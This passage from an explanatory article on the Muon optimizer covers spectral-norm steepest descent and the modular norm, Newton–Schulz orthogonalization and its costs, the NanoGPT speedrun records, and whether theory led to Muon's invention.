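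½ · (fan-in/fan-out) · (spectral norm of ΔW)².

Steepest descent under the spectral norm minimizes the resulting upper bound on the loss, so in this model it cannot raise the loss. This is Bernstein and Newhouse's main argument for the spectral norm. The same inequality holds less tightly for the Frobenius norm, which is at least as large as the spectral norm, so the argument does not exclude other norms. The spectral bound can also be loose, because it allows for inputs in every direction, including directions that rarely occur in the data.

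The factor fan-in/fan-out disappears if we measure vectors by the root-mean-square (RMS) size of their entries instead of their length. The norm of a matrix is then the most it can increase a vector's RMS size, which equals √(fan-in/fan-out) times its spectral norm. In this RMS-to-RMS norm, the extra term is at most ½‖ΔW‖², so the sharpness is 1 at any width. A matrix of norm one has spectral norm √(fan-out/fan-in), exactly as the spectral condition requires. The best step of norm one is

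√(fan-out/fan-in) · UVᵀ.

For a layer from 1,000 units to 4,000, this is 2UVᵀ. With a fixed learning rate, the step's spectral norm stays at the scale the condition requires at any width, so the learning rate needs no separate correction for width. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) describes muP and Shampoo as partial approximations to the same duality map. The square-root factor gives muP's scaling, and UVᵀ is Shampoo's update without accumulation.

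The muP rule for Adam assumes that updates keep a low stable rank, which is disputed. Orthogonalization also avoids the need for this assumption, because the spectral norm of UVᵀ is one whatever the rank of the gradient.

Other layers need other norms. Bernstein and Newhouse choose each one by asking what kind of vector enters the layer and what kind should leave it:

| Layer | Norm of the weights | Best step of norm one |
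|---|---|---|
| Linear | √(fan-in/fan-out) × spectral norm | √(fan-out/fan-in) · UVᵀ |
| Embedding | largest RMS size of any column | each gradient column divided by its RMS size |
| Convolution with a k×k kernel | k² × the largest linear-layer norm among its k² matrices | (1/k²) · √(fan-out/fan-in) · UVᵀ for each matrix |

In an embedding layer, the first layer of a language model, each token selects one column of the matrix. The largest possible effect of an update is therefore the size of its largest column, and the best step moves every column by the same amount. A token that occurs once in a batch gets as large a step as one that occurs a thousand times. So an embedding matrix and a linear layer's matrix can need different update rules even when they have the same shape.

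A convolution layer, used for images, applies a separate matrix at each of the k² positions in a k×k window and adds the results. If every matrix took a full step, the total change could be k² times the intended size. Each matrix therefore takes 1/k² of a full step, which is one ninth for a 3×3 window.

### Combining the layers

These norms do not determine how to divide a step among the layers of a network. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) solves this by treating each layer as a module and giving rules for combining modules into larger ones. Each module has a function, a norm, a sensitivity s and a mass m. The sensitivity estimates how much the module can amplify a change in its input. The mass, which the user may choose, sets the module's share of the learning.

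A module is well-normed if two inequalities hold to first order. Changing the weights by Δw must change the output by at most ‖Δw‖, and changing the input by Δx must change the output by at most s‖Δx‖. When module 1 feeds into module 2, their masses add to m = m₁ + m₂, their sensitivities multiply, and the combined norm is

‖(w₁, w₂)‖ = max( s₂ · (m/m₁) · ‖w₁‖, (m/m₂) · ‖w₂‖ ).

When two modules receive the same input in parallel, their sensitivities add and s₂ no longer appears in the formula. Applying these two rules repeatedly gives a norm for an entire Transformer.

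If two layers in sequence have masses 1 and 3, each has sensitivity 1, and the total step has norm 0.1, then the first layer's update has norm 0.025 and the second's has norm 0.075. Together they change the output by at most 0.1 to first order. If the second layer had sensitivity 2, it could double the effect of any change in the first, so the norm of the first layer's update would fall to 0.0125.

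The formula uses a maximum so that each layer has its own limit. Steepest descent then moves every layer as far as its limit allows, just as it makes all singular values of the update equal under the spectral norm. In 2017, Thomas Flynn added the layers' norms together instead. Bernstein and Newhouse point out that steepest descent then changes only one layer at each step, because the layers share a single limit and the largest gain comes from using all of it on the layer where it helps most.

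### What the modular norm guarantees

Large and colleagues proved that joining well-normed modules by these rules produces another well-normed module. For modules side by side, this requires defining the size of the combined output as the sum of the sizes of the two outputs. They also proved that a layer's contribution to the first-order change in the output is at most the step's norm times the layer's fraction of the total mass.

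Their results on curvature extend the guarantee for the linear model to deep networks. Suppose L blocks are stacked so that each step passes on (L−1)/L of its input plus 1/L of the block's output. If each block is well-normed, has sensitivity 1, and has second derivatives of at most α with respect to its weights, γ with respect to its inputs, and β with respect to one of each (the mixed derivatives), then the second derivatives of the whole stack with respect to its weights are at most α + β + γ/3, however many blocks there are. Zheng and colleagues later derived the same 1/L factor for blocks with two matrices.

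A bound on the loss follows. If the error measure has slope at most σ and curvature at most τ with respect to the network's output, and α now bounds the second derivatives of the whole network, the error in the linear estimate is at most

½(σα + τ)‖Δw‖².

This is the penalty in steepest descent, with λ = σα + τ. It holds at finite width, without the limits or probability arguments used in the original muP derivation.

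The guarantee has conditions that real training can violate. A linear layer is well-normed only while its weights and inputs have norm at most one. Large and colleagues initialized the weights within this limit but did not enforce it during training. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) similarly objects that Muon limits the spectral norm of its updates but not of the weights, and proposes an optimizer that constrains both. For attention layers, Large and colleagues could prove a bound only after dividing the attention scores by the query dimension instead of its square root, the usual choice.

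The constants are also too uncertain to set a learning rate. For the cross-entropy loss, τ depends on the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ could be 25,000 in the worst case, or about 1 under an assumption that the researchers suspect is "dubious". The theory therefore determines the form of the step, but people still have to tune its size by experiment.

### Tests of transfer across width and depth

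Large and colleagues tested whether the best learning rate for a small network would also suit a larger one. They divided each layer's Adam or SGD update by its norm rather than using the duality map. This changes the update's size but not its direction. In the 2×2 example, dividing the raw gradient by its norm, 3, would give a gain of 3.33, whereas the duality map would give the identity, with a gain of 4.

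They trained small GPT-style models on web text for 10,000 steps, varying the width of models with three Transformer blocks and the number of blocks in models of width 128. They also trained two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10. With normalized updates, the best learning rate stayed roughly constant across width and depth. Normalized SGD often performed nearly as well as Adam and used less memory, because it does not store a running average of squared gradients.

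The improvement was clearer for width than for depth. Large and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in their architecture, including smaller contributions from each block, which already helped ordinary Adam. With these changes and orthogonal initial weights, the best learning rate transferred better than in a standard implementation, even without normalized updates, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the norm. Normalization also lengthened training from 101 to 124 seconds (about 23%) in one test on a small network.

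The masses also have to be tuned. When every layer had mass 1, adding blocks reduced the share of learning in the input and output layers, and the learning rate transferred poorly across depth. Fixing the total mass of the hidden layers solved this. In one type of image classifier, with the input and output layers each having mass 1, a hidden-layer total of 0.5 worked best at every depth. For the GPT-style models, totals from about 5 to 10 were reasonable, and the best total for a small model also suited a larger one. In a similar test on small language models, *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) varied the ratio of the step limits for embedding and hidden layers. It calls the evidence that the best ratio and learning rate transfer across depth encouraging but preliminary.

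Bernstein and Newhouse (2025) tested the duality map itself in the conference version of *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*. They trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, at widths from 32 to 4,096 and with 10 to 20 learning rates at each width. The best learning rate for Adam fell as the networks widened, and muP mostly corrected this. With the duality map, the best rate was fairly stable, and the final training loss was much lower than with Adam, with or without muP. This supports the claim that one update rule can provide both learning-rate transfer and faster training, but only for small image classifiers. The experiment compared training loss after equal numbers of steps, so it does not measure accuracy on new images or the time per step.

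A second experiment qualifies the observation that individual weights hardly move in very wide networks. Bernstein and Newhouse set some initial weights in a 1,024-unit hidden layer to zero, in the shape of the letter "a", and trained the network for 1,000 steps. Training with the duality map at the highest stable learning rate erased the letter. Ordinary gradient descent left it visible and reached lower training accuracy.

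The reason is the rank of the updates. At this width, an update whose 1,024 singular values all equal one has entries 32 times larger than those of a rank-one update with the same spectral norm, and as large as those of orthogonal initial weights. How far individual weights move therefore depends on the width, the optimizer, and the batch size, which limits the rank of the gradient and therefore of UVᵀ.

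Using the duality map in training requires computing UVᵀ for every hidden matrix at every step. A full singular value decomposition is slow, so Bernstein and Newhouse proposed approximating UVᵀ by Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication.

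## How does Muon compute its update, and what does that cost?

Muon pushes the singular values of each hidden weight matrix's momentum towards one, then moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the result. The name is short for MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz. Keller Jordan and several collaborators created it in 2024 during a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible (Simons Foundation, *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, 2026).

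### The algorithm line by line

PyTorch's *Muon*, the documentation for the version in a widely used neural-network library, gives these steps for each hidden weight matrix W:

1. Compute the gradient G on a batch of data.
2. Update the momentum: M ← 0.95M + G, starting from M = 0.
3. Form the Nesterov combination N = G + 0.95M.
4. Divide N by its Frobenius norm and call the result X.
5. Replace X by 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times.
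6. Apply weight decay: W ← W − ηλW, where λ is now the decay coefficient.
7. Take the step W ← W − η · √max(1, fan-out/fan-in) · X.

Step 3 gives the newest gradient more influence. In M, the three latest gradients have weights 1, 0.95 and 0.9025, from newest to oldest. In N they have weights 1.95, 0.9025 and 0.857, so the newest gradient counts about twice as much as the one before it. Jordan's team chose this form, and applied momentum before orthogonalization, because both choices worked better in experiments.

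Step 4 discards the size of N, so Muon's steps don't shrink with the gradient, unlike those of true steepest descent. They shrink only if a schedule lowers η.

The factor in step 7 matches the spectral condition when a layer has more outputs than inputs, but not when it has fewer. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the condition gives 1/2, but Muon uses 1. This difference doesn't affect the scaling with width as long as the ratio of outputs to inputs stays fixed. PyTorch also offers a different factor that Moonshot AI introduced.

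### Which weights AdamW keeps

Muon trains only the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) recommend AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer, and all vector and scalar parameters, such as biases. In image networks, AdamW also trains the first convolutional layer.

A vector has only one singular value, its length, so orthogonalizing a vector update would only rescale it. Embeddings are not orthogonalized because the modular norm limits each of their columns separately. AdamW does not take the step derived from this norm, but it doesn't mix the columns either.

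The theory gives no comparable reason to exclude the output layer from Muon. That layer multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix, so Bernstein and Newhouse's rules would apply to it as they do to any other linear layer. Jordan's team used AdamW for it because the results were better.

Muon's update also depends on how the weights are grouped into matrices. Many Transformer implementations store an attention layer's query, key and value matrices as one large matrix. This makes no difference to AdamW, which rescales each weight separately. But Vlado Boza, one of Muon's contributors, found that Muon works better when it orthogonalizes the three matrices separately.

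### Why the polynomial changes only the singular values

Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for multiplying matrices, so Newton–Schulz iteration suits them much better than an exact singular value decomposition. In *The Polar Express*, Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) found that using the exact decomposition to train GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, doubled the time each training step took. Newton–Schulz iteration also remains stable in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has two or three significant digits and that GPUs process especially fast.

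To see how it works, write X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so VᵀV is the identity and

XXᵀ = UΣVᵀVΣUᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ.

Multiplying X by this matrix once gives UΣ³Vᵀ, and multiplying it twice gives UΣ⁵Vᵀ. So for any numbers a, b and c,

aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X = U(aΣ + bΣ³ + cΣ⁵)Vᵀ.

Each iteration leaves U and V unchanged and maps each singular value x to f(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵. It changes thousands of singular values at once without computing any of them. The polynomial must be odd because even powers lose either U or V. For example, XXᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ no longer contains V.

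Applied repeatedly, f must move every number between 0 and 1 close to 1. The classical choice is f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³. Step 4 divides by the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the largest singular value, so the singular values start between 0 and 1. Without this division, the iteration could diverge. With Muon's coefficients, a singular value of 1.3 would become 1.53 and then 5.20.

### One singular value through five steps

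Muon uses

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. Further steps would not settle it. Even a singular value of exactly 1 moves to 0.70, since the three coefficients add up to 0.701. The coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, by contrast, do converge to 1. This table compares the two sets on a moderate and a very small singular value:

| Coefficients | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
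|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| Convergent | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.11 |
| Convergent | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.096 |

The convergent set is more accurate for a singular value of 0.1, but it leaves one of 0.003 at less than a tenth of the target. Near zero, the higher powers hardly matter and f(x) is about *a*x, so five steps can enlarge a tiny singular value by a factor of up to *a*⁵, which is about 485 for Muon and 32 for the convergent set. Jordan's team therefore made *a* as large as they could while keeping the final values roughly between 0.7 and 1.3. Jordan (2024) gives the range after repeated steps as 0.68 to 1.13 in *Modded-NanoGPT*.

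The errors can be considerable. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), used earlier, has singular values 3 and 1. Dividing by the Frobenius norm scales these to 0.95 and 0.32, and five steps turn them into 0.75 and 1.13, so the direction in which the gradient was three times stronger gets the smaller step. Exact orthogonalization would give the identity matrix, but Muon's result has rows (0.94, −0.19) and (−0.19, 0.94).

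### How much accuracy training needs

These errors seem to do little harm. In *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?*, Huang (2026) trained GPT-2 Small with one to five of Muon's orthogonalization steps and compared the results with exact orthogonalization. The final loss was 3.3729 with one step, 3.2822 with five, and 3.2809 with either four steps or exact orthogonalization. Two other random seeds showed the same pattern. *FIRE* (2026), which orthogonalizes a network's weights when restarting training, uses the convergent coefficients for accuracy but reports no significant difference when using Muon's instead.

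Some theory also supports this tolerance. *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton--Schulz Orthogonalization* (2026) proves, for the model it analyses, that Muon reaches any chosen training loss within a finite number of updates. The proof relies on two constants that describe the five-step map and doesn't require the resulting singular values to be close to one.

Better coefficients can still help. Polar Express, by Amsel and colleagues, uses a different polynomial at each step. It assumes that the singular values start between 0.001 and 1 and picks the fifth-degree odd polynomial with the smallest worst-case distance from 1 on that interval. This polynomial maps the interval to a narrower one, which is used to pick the next polynomial in the same way, and so on. Amsel and colleagues prove that choosing the polynomials one at a time like this gives the best possible sequence.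 A program can compute all the coefficients in advance, so a step takes the same amount of computation as with Muon's original polynomial.

With both methods using five steps, Polar Express lowered the final loss of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) from 3.398 to 3.340 after training on 1 billion tokens. In a run on 10 billion tokens, the difference was only 0.008 (2.913 against 2.921). Huang found a difference of 0.0024 on GPT-2 Small. Amsel and colleagues saw no improvement from increasing accuracy beyond six steps, even with the exact decomposition. According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), PyTorch implements the original polynomial, while the code for the speed competition uses Polar Express.

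Very small singular values may become a bigger problem in larger models. In *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) first tested how many directions matter by orthogonalizing only the strongest ones and dropping the rest. Keeping half of them did little harm, keeping a quarter made training 10–20% less efficient per token, and keeping a tenth made it about 50% less efficient.

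They then divided the momentum by its Frobenius norm and measured the singular values in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One singular value was often at least ten times larger than the others, most of which were close to zero. The typical singular value shrank as models grew, roughly as the −0.25 power of the parameter count in most layers, but as fast as the −0.96 power in some late layers. At these rates, a tenfold increase in parameters would shrink it to about 56% of its size in most layers and 11% in the late layers where it fell fastest.

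If these trends continue, five steps will remain enough for most layers of the largest models but will fail to orthogonalize many directions in some late layers. This prediction extrapolates from much smaller models, and Huang's comparisons don't settle it because their largest model had only 4 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4, a large model, uses ten steps throughout, while Magakyan and colleagues propose choosing the number for each layer.

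### Arithmetic, time and memory

Multiplying a p×q matrix by a q×r matrix takes about 2pqr operations. For a weight matrix with short side m and long side n, the program first transposes X if it has more rows than columns, so that XXᵀ is m×m. Each Newton–Schulz step then needs three matrix multiplications: computing XXᵀ takes 2nm² operations, squaring it takes 2m³, and multiplying X by the combined result takes 2nm². The total is 4nm² + 2m³, which is at most 6nm² because m ≤ n.

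Ordinary training takes about 6nm operations per token for the same matrix, 2nm to compute the layer's output and 4nm to compute gradients. For a batch of B tokens, this comes to 6nmB. Dividing the two totals shows that Muon's extra arithmetic is at most

(number of steps) · m/B.

Jordan calculated the overhead for two cases. The speed competition used a model of width 768 and batches of 524,288 tokens, so five steps added at most 5 · 768/524,288, or 0.7%. Llama 405B, which Meta trained with a different optimizer, has a width of 16,384 and used batches of about 16 million tokens, so Muon would have added at most 0.5%.

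The overhead is low because Muon orthogonalizes each matrix once per batch, however many tokens the batch contains. Smaller batches increase the overhead. At Llama's width, a batch of 1 million tokens would raise the upper limit on it to 8%. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the overhead is three quarters of the limit.

Arithmetic is only part of Muon's running time. Jordan reports that Muon added less than 2% to the time of the competition runs, but this required careful programming. Distributing Muon's work among the eight GPUs cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, presumably because each GPU had previously repeated the whole calculation. Large clusters split single matrices across many GPUs, and moving the pieces between them takes additional time.

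Later methods reduce the amount of computation. Huang replaced the fifth-degree polynomial with third-degree ones whose coefficients change at each step. This avoids squaring XXᵀ, so five steps need ten matrix multiplications instead of fifteen. Orthogonalization ran 1.16 to 1.52 times as fast as with Polar Express, depending on the matrix's shape. The losses of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters stayed within about 0.001 of those with Muon's original polynomial. *Gram Newton-Schulz* runs the iteration on the small square matrix XXᵀ instead of X, and reports that this cuts the optimizer's running time by up to half in models like Kimi K2.

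Muon also saves memory. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, whereas Muon stores only M. For a billion hidden weights in 32-bit format, this reduces the optimizer's memory from 8 gigabytes to 4. The layers that AdamW trains still need both averages.

### The first speed records

Muon's first results came from two competitions in 2024. In one, competitors train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. Muon lowered the record from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Jordan says that many of Muon's design choices, including the non-convergent coefficients, came from experiments on this task.

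The other is the NanoGPT speedrun, based on code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Competitors train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed set of web text reaches 3.28, the level of Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 Small. They may change almost anything except the stream of training and test data. Because results vary from run to run, entrants must provide enough runs to show with statistical significance (p < 0.01) that the average loss meets the target. These are some of the records:

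| Date | Main change | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Karpathy's baseline | 45 |
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate and a new position encoding | 31.4 |
| 4 October 2024 | Muon | 24.9 |
| 11 October 2024 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 |
| 14 October 2024 | Changes to the architecture | 15.2 |
| 18 October 2024 | Muon's work distributed among the GPUs | 13.1 |
| 16 January 2025 | Many further changes | 2.99 |

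Replacing AdamW with Muon made training 1.26 times as fast, and improvements a week later raised this to 1.41. Jordan and colleagues put Muon's contribution at 1.35, which matches neither ratio. The 24.9-minute record is the only one in the list without a training log. Most of the overall fifteenfold gain came from other changes, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that such changes later cut the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

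Jordan argues that a competition is better evidence than an ordinary paper, where a new optimizer often wins because nobody tuned AdamW properly. AdamW needs less time per step than Muon, so if better settings let it learn as much from each token, a competitor could take the record by switching back to it. As of Jordan's December 2024 write-up, no one had done so in the twelve records after Muon's. The argument weakens over time, though, because competitors tune the rest of the program to work with Muon, which puts AdamW at a disadvantage.

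The competition model is tiny by current standards, so Jordan's team also scaled the October program up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model matched GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 model of that size, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage. The run cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline, but it also changed the architecture. When only the optimizer differed, the gain was smaller. Training on eight H100 GPUs took 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW.

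## Did the theory produce Muon, or explain it afterwards?

Bernstein and Newhouse published their derivation of UVᵀ in September 2024, and Jordan announced Muon on 4 October. Jordan's team had seen a draft of the paper, so the theory could have led to the optimizer. But other researchers had reached the same update from different starting points, some as early as 2015, and much of Muon's design came from experiments.

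The claim that the theory produced Muon can mean that the idea for the update came from the theory, that the theory provided an efficient way to compute it, or that the theory showed practitioners how to scale it for larger layers. The evidence on scaling comes mainly from later, larger models. The other two claims depend on what happened in or before 2024.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
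|---|---|
| October 2023 | Yang, Simon and Bernstein publish the spectral condition |
| May 2024 | Large and colleagues publish the modular norm |
| September 2024 | Bernstein and Newhouse derive UVᵀ from the spectral norm and propose Newton–Schulz iteration |
| 4 October 2024 | Jordan announces Muon, with the 24.9-minute speed record |
| Later in autumn 2024 | Bernstein and Newhouse release the preprint on modular duality |
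| December 2024 | Jordan and six co-authors publish the write-up of Muon |
| 2025 | Bernstein publishes a blog post, *Deriving Muon*, and the modular duality paper appears at a conference |

Bernstein is an author of every theoretical work in this table. According to the December write-up, he had been posting on X about steepest descent under the spectral norm for several months before Muon existed. The speedrun's record list, which Jordan maintains, credits the 24.9-minute run to him and Bernstein. In *Muon optimizer*, the page for the code, Jordan names Bernstein and Newhouse among the seven people to cite for the algorithm.

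So the theory did more than explain a finished algorithm, because the derivation came first and one of the people who wrote it contributed to the first record. The preprint on modular duality came too late to have produced Muon, but its rule for a linear layer was already in the September paper.

The record list dates Muon's first record to 4 October, but the December write-up dates it to 15 October. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Jordan's announcement on X is from 4 October and already describes orthogonalizing the update from SGD with Nesterov momentum.

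### Who supplied Newton–Schulz iteration

The theorists' contribution is clearest in how Muon computes its update. Jordan's team described Muon's origins in the speedrun's code repository. Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, a catalogue page for a modified version of that code, has a copy of this account. The latest record in the copy is from 10 November 2024, so the team wrote the account within weeks of the first record, before any large company had announced that it used Muon.

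In this account, the team traces its use of Newton–Schulz iteration to Bernstein and Newhouse. Bernstein sent the team a draft of his paper with Newhouse, which led them to try several versions of the iteration. According to the account, Muon would have been "too slow to be useful" with a singular value decomposition. The doubled step time that Amsel and colleagues later measured supports this, since it would have more than cancelled Muon's gain in the speedrun.

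Bernstein and Newhouse list Newton–Schulz in an appendix as one of four ways to compute UVᵀ, along with an exact decomposition, a randomized approximation to that decomposition, and a Newton iteration for inverse matrix roots. They do not single out a best method, saying that the choice may depend on the matrix and the available hardware, and they report no training results for any of the four. Jordan's team chose between them by experiment. The iteration for inverse roots, which Shampoo implementations use, needed at least 32-bit arithmetic to stay stable, while Newton–Schulz worked in 16-bit.

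The team also changed the iteration. The appendix gives the classical cubic, 1.5x − 0.5x³, which multiplies a singular value near zero by only 1.5 per step. The cubic would need about fifteen steps, or thirty matrix multiplications, to enlarge a tiny singular value as much as Muon's polynomial does in five steps, or fifteen multiplications.

Bernstein and Newhouse mention higher-degree polynomials and suggest tuning the coefficients with the help of a graph, but they wanted the polynomial to approximate a function that sends every positive number to exactly 1. Jordan's team found that training didn't need this accuracy, so they gave up convergence for speed. The current text of the paper doesn't show how much of the tuning advice was in the draft, because Bernstein and Newhouse revised it after its first release.

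Theorists and engineers also worked together on the details. Bernstein told Jordan that he could tune the coefficients of an early version further. Bernstein and two contributors to the speedrun, Jiacheng You and Franz Cesista, also found a way to reduce the arithmetic in each step.

Bernstein and Newhouse adapted the iteration from a formula in Nicholas Higham's 2008 textbook on matrix functions. They learned only after releasing their paper that Zdislav Kovarik had published it in 1970, and Åke Björck and C. Bowie in 1971. Their contribution was to connect this old method with an optimizer whose update it could compute. The claim that the theorists supplied a way to compute the update is therefore well supported, and the strongest evidence comes from the people who built Muon, although the fast version of the iteration came from experiments.

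### The theorists' case for a derivation

In their preprint on modular duality, Bernstein and Newhouse present the update as correcting a basic mistake in gradient descent. They argue that subtracting a gradient from the weights fails a "type check", like a program that tries to add two incompatible kinds of data. The gradient is a rule that takes a change in the weights and returns the predicted change in the loss. Mathematicians call such a rule a dual vector. It belongs to a different space from the weights, even though both can be written as lists of numbers of the same length.

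The distinction matters because the effect of a gradient step depends on the units of the weights. Suppose the loss has gradient g with respect to a weight w. Storing the weight as w′ = 10w leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the gradient with respect to w′ is g/10. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes w′ by ηg/10 and therefore w by ηg/100, which is a hundred times smaller than the original step. A duality map avoids this problem if its norm measures how much a change in the weights can affect the layer's output, since that effect is the same in either unit.

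On this view, Muon approximately applies the duality map for a linear layer to the momentum. According to the preprint's abstract, "a variant of our methods" set the NanoGPT records. In the 2025 conference version, Bernstein and Newhouse write that their methods "were used in the Muon optimizer".

Muon is more accurately called a "variant", because it uses AdamW for the embedding and output layers and does not use masses to divide learning between layers. Its scaling factor also differs from the theory's for layers with fewer outputs than inputs. PyTorch offers the factor from Bernstein's *Deriving Muon* as a separate option.

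Bernstein's 2025 post, *Deriving Muon*, also brings the theory closer to the algorithm by replacing the 2024 penalty on step size with a fixed limit. According to a set of reader's notes with the same title, the derivation minimizes ⟨G, ΔW⟩ while requiring that the norm of ΔW be at most η. The best step for a square layer is then −η·UVᵀ. The size of this step does not depend on the size of the gradient, which matches Muon, whereas the 2024 penalty multiplies the step by the gradient's nuclear norm.

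A derivation published after the algorithm can show that the update follows from certain assumptions, but it can't show that Muon's inventors found the update that way. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) nevertheless cites Jordan's team as well as Bernstein and Newhouse for introducing Muon.

Jordan's own write-up gives the theory a smaller role. It first suggests, half-jokingly, that orthogonalizing updates is a good idea because it simply is. It then offers the analysis of Shampoo as a theoretical motivation and observations of real updates as an empirical one.

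### Earlier routes to the same update

Shampoo came from a different theory, one that did not involve feature learning or the spectral norm. Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer designed it as an extension of AdaGrad, an optimizer from online convex optimization. In that field, a learner repeatedly chooses a set of weights and is then given a bowl-shaped loss function. The goal is to do nearly as well overall as the best fixed choice of weights. AdaGrad preconditions the gradient, meaning it takes smaller steps in directions where past gradients were large. Shampoo does the same with whole matrices.

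Shampoo's update becomes UVᵀ only when it stops accumulating past gradients, as the earlier algebra showed. But AdaGrad's guarantees depend on those past gradients, so Shampoo's original theory gives no reason to use UVᵀ either. Someone had to notice that the version without accumulation was interesting in itself. Rohan Anil, who had helped scale up Shampoo in 2020, posted about the same algebra on X two days after Jordan's announcement. His post is too late to count as an independent discovery of Muon, but it suggests that Shampoo's developers were close to finding it themselves.

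*What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* reaches the same update through whitening, a transformation that makes the components of the gradient uncorrelated and equal in size. Exact whitening would require a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the layer. Shampoo approximates this matrix with two smaller ones, and dropping its averages over past gradients again gives UVᵀ.

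The closest precursor is the work of David Carlson and colleagues. After their work on restricted Boltzmann machines, they applied orthogonalized gradients to ordinary neural networks in a second 2015 paper. According to Bernstein and Newhouse, Carlson's group chose the spectral norm for each linear layer because it gives natural upper bounds on the network's loss. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* used this kind of argument for its linear model nine years later. Carlson and colleagues also expected exact decompositions to be slow, so they approximated them with a randomized method.

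A theory based on norms did suggest the update before anyone built Muon, but that theory predates the spectral condition by eight years and does not rely on infinitely wide networks. Bernstein and Newhouse discuss it as closely related to their own work. Jordan's write-up did not cover it until he added a section in July 2025.

In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues proposed Orthogonal-SGDM, an optimizer close to Muon. It orthogonalizes each gradient with a singular value decomposition and then applies momentum to the results, whereas Muon applies momentum before orthogonalizing.

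The order of averaging and orthogonalizing matters because orthogonalization discards size. For a 1×1 matrix, it returns the sign. If three successive gradients are 3, −1 and −1, their average is positive, but the average of their signs is negative, because the two small gradients now outweigh the large one. Averaging first also cancels some of the noise before orthogonalization raises weak directions to full strength. However, Jordan's team chose the order by experiment, not from this argument.

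### Why the earlier methods did not spread

Slow computation was one obstacle. Carlson's and Tuddenham's methods relied on exact or approximate singular value decompositions, and Shampoo computes inverse fourth roots in high-precision arithmetic. Each method could make more progress per step, but the extra running time could cancel that advantage.

The results were also less convincing than Muon's. Carlson and colleagues reported substantial savings in running time, but only for small networks. Their method had no momentum, which Jordan's team found necessary for the best performance. In Tuddenham's best experimental setting, well-tuned SGD with momentum beat the new optimizer. Jordan suggests this may be why nobody had cited the paper before his own write-up.

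Good results alone might not have persuaded companies to adopt an earlier orthogonalizing method. Jordan describes the research literature as a "graveyard of dead optimizers" that claimed to beat AdamW, and companies had little reason to believe another such claim. The speedrun gave Muon a public test, and no earlier orthogonalizing method had passed a comparable one. Shampoo, which won AlgoPerf, is a partial exception. Bernstein and Newhouse presented Newton–Schulz iteration as a way to compute Shampoo's update.

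### Would Muon exist without the theory?

The work on infinite width and feature learning contributed least to Muon's update. The spectral condition does not determine an update's direction, and both the 2023 paper and the modular norm paper of May 2024 only rescaled updates. Bernstein and Newhouse later called the second paper's incomplete use of the modular norm a shortcoming.

The derivation in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* doesn't need the spectral condition either. Bernstein and Newhouse cite it when they choose norms for particular layers, and as evidence that better norms help learning rates to transfer. The formula UVᵀ and the iteration that computes it don't depend on any result about width, so the mathematics of Muon's update would hold without the earlier theory. The theory may still have influenced Muon's history, because Bernstein co-wrote the spectral condition paper a year before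 he promoted spectral descent. That work may have drawn his attention to the spectral norm, but the published accounts don't describe how he came to the idea.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the 2024 work on steepest descent. In his account, Jordan credits the draft with the use of Newton–Schulz iteration but does not say who first proposed orthogonalizing the momentum. The team may already have been working on such an optimizer when the draft arrived, and the first record has no training log that could help settle this. Bernstein had been posting about spectral descent for months and shared the credit for that record, so the theory probably suggested the update as well, though this is not proven.

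Someone might well have developed Muon before long without this theory, since most of the ingredients were already available. Shampoo was attracting attention, the iteration was in a textbook, and Jordan had two competitions in which to test ideas quickly. But orthogonalized updates had been available since 2015 without becoming popular, and when Tuddenham and colleagues combined them with momentum in 2022, they still computed a full decomposition. Muon set its first record within weeks of the paper that connected the update with a fast way to compute it. Given the timing and Jordan's testimony, the theory probably led to Muon sooner, but there is no good way to estimate how much sooner.

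## What had to change before Muon could train Kimi K2, and who uses it now?

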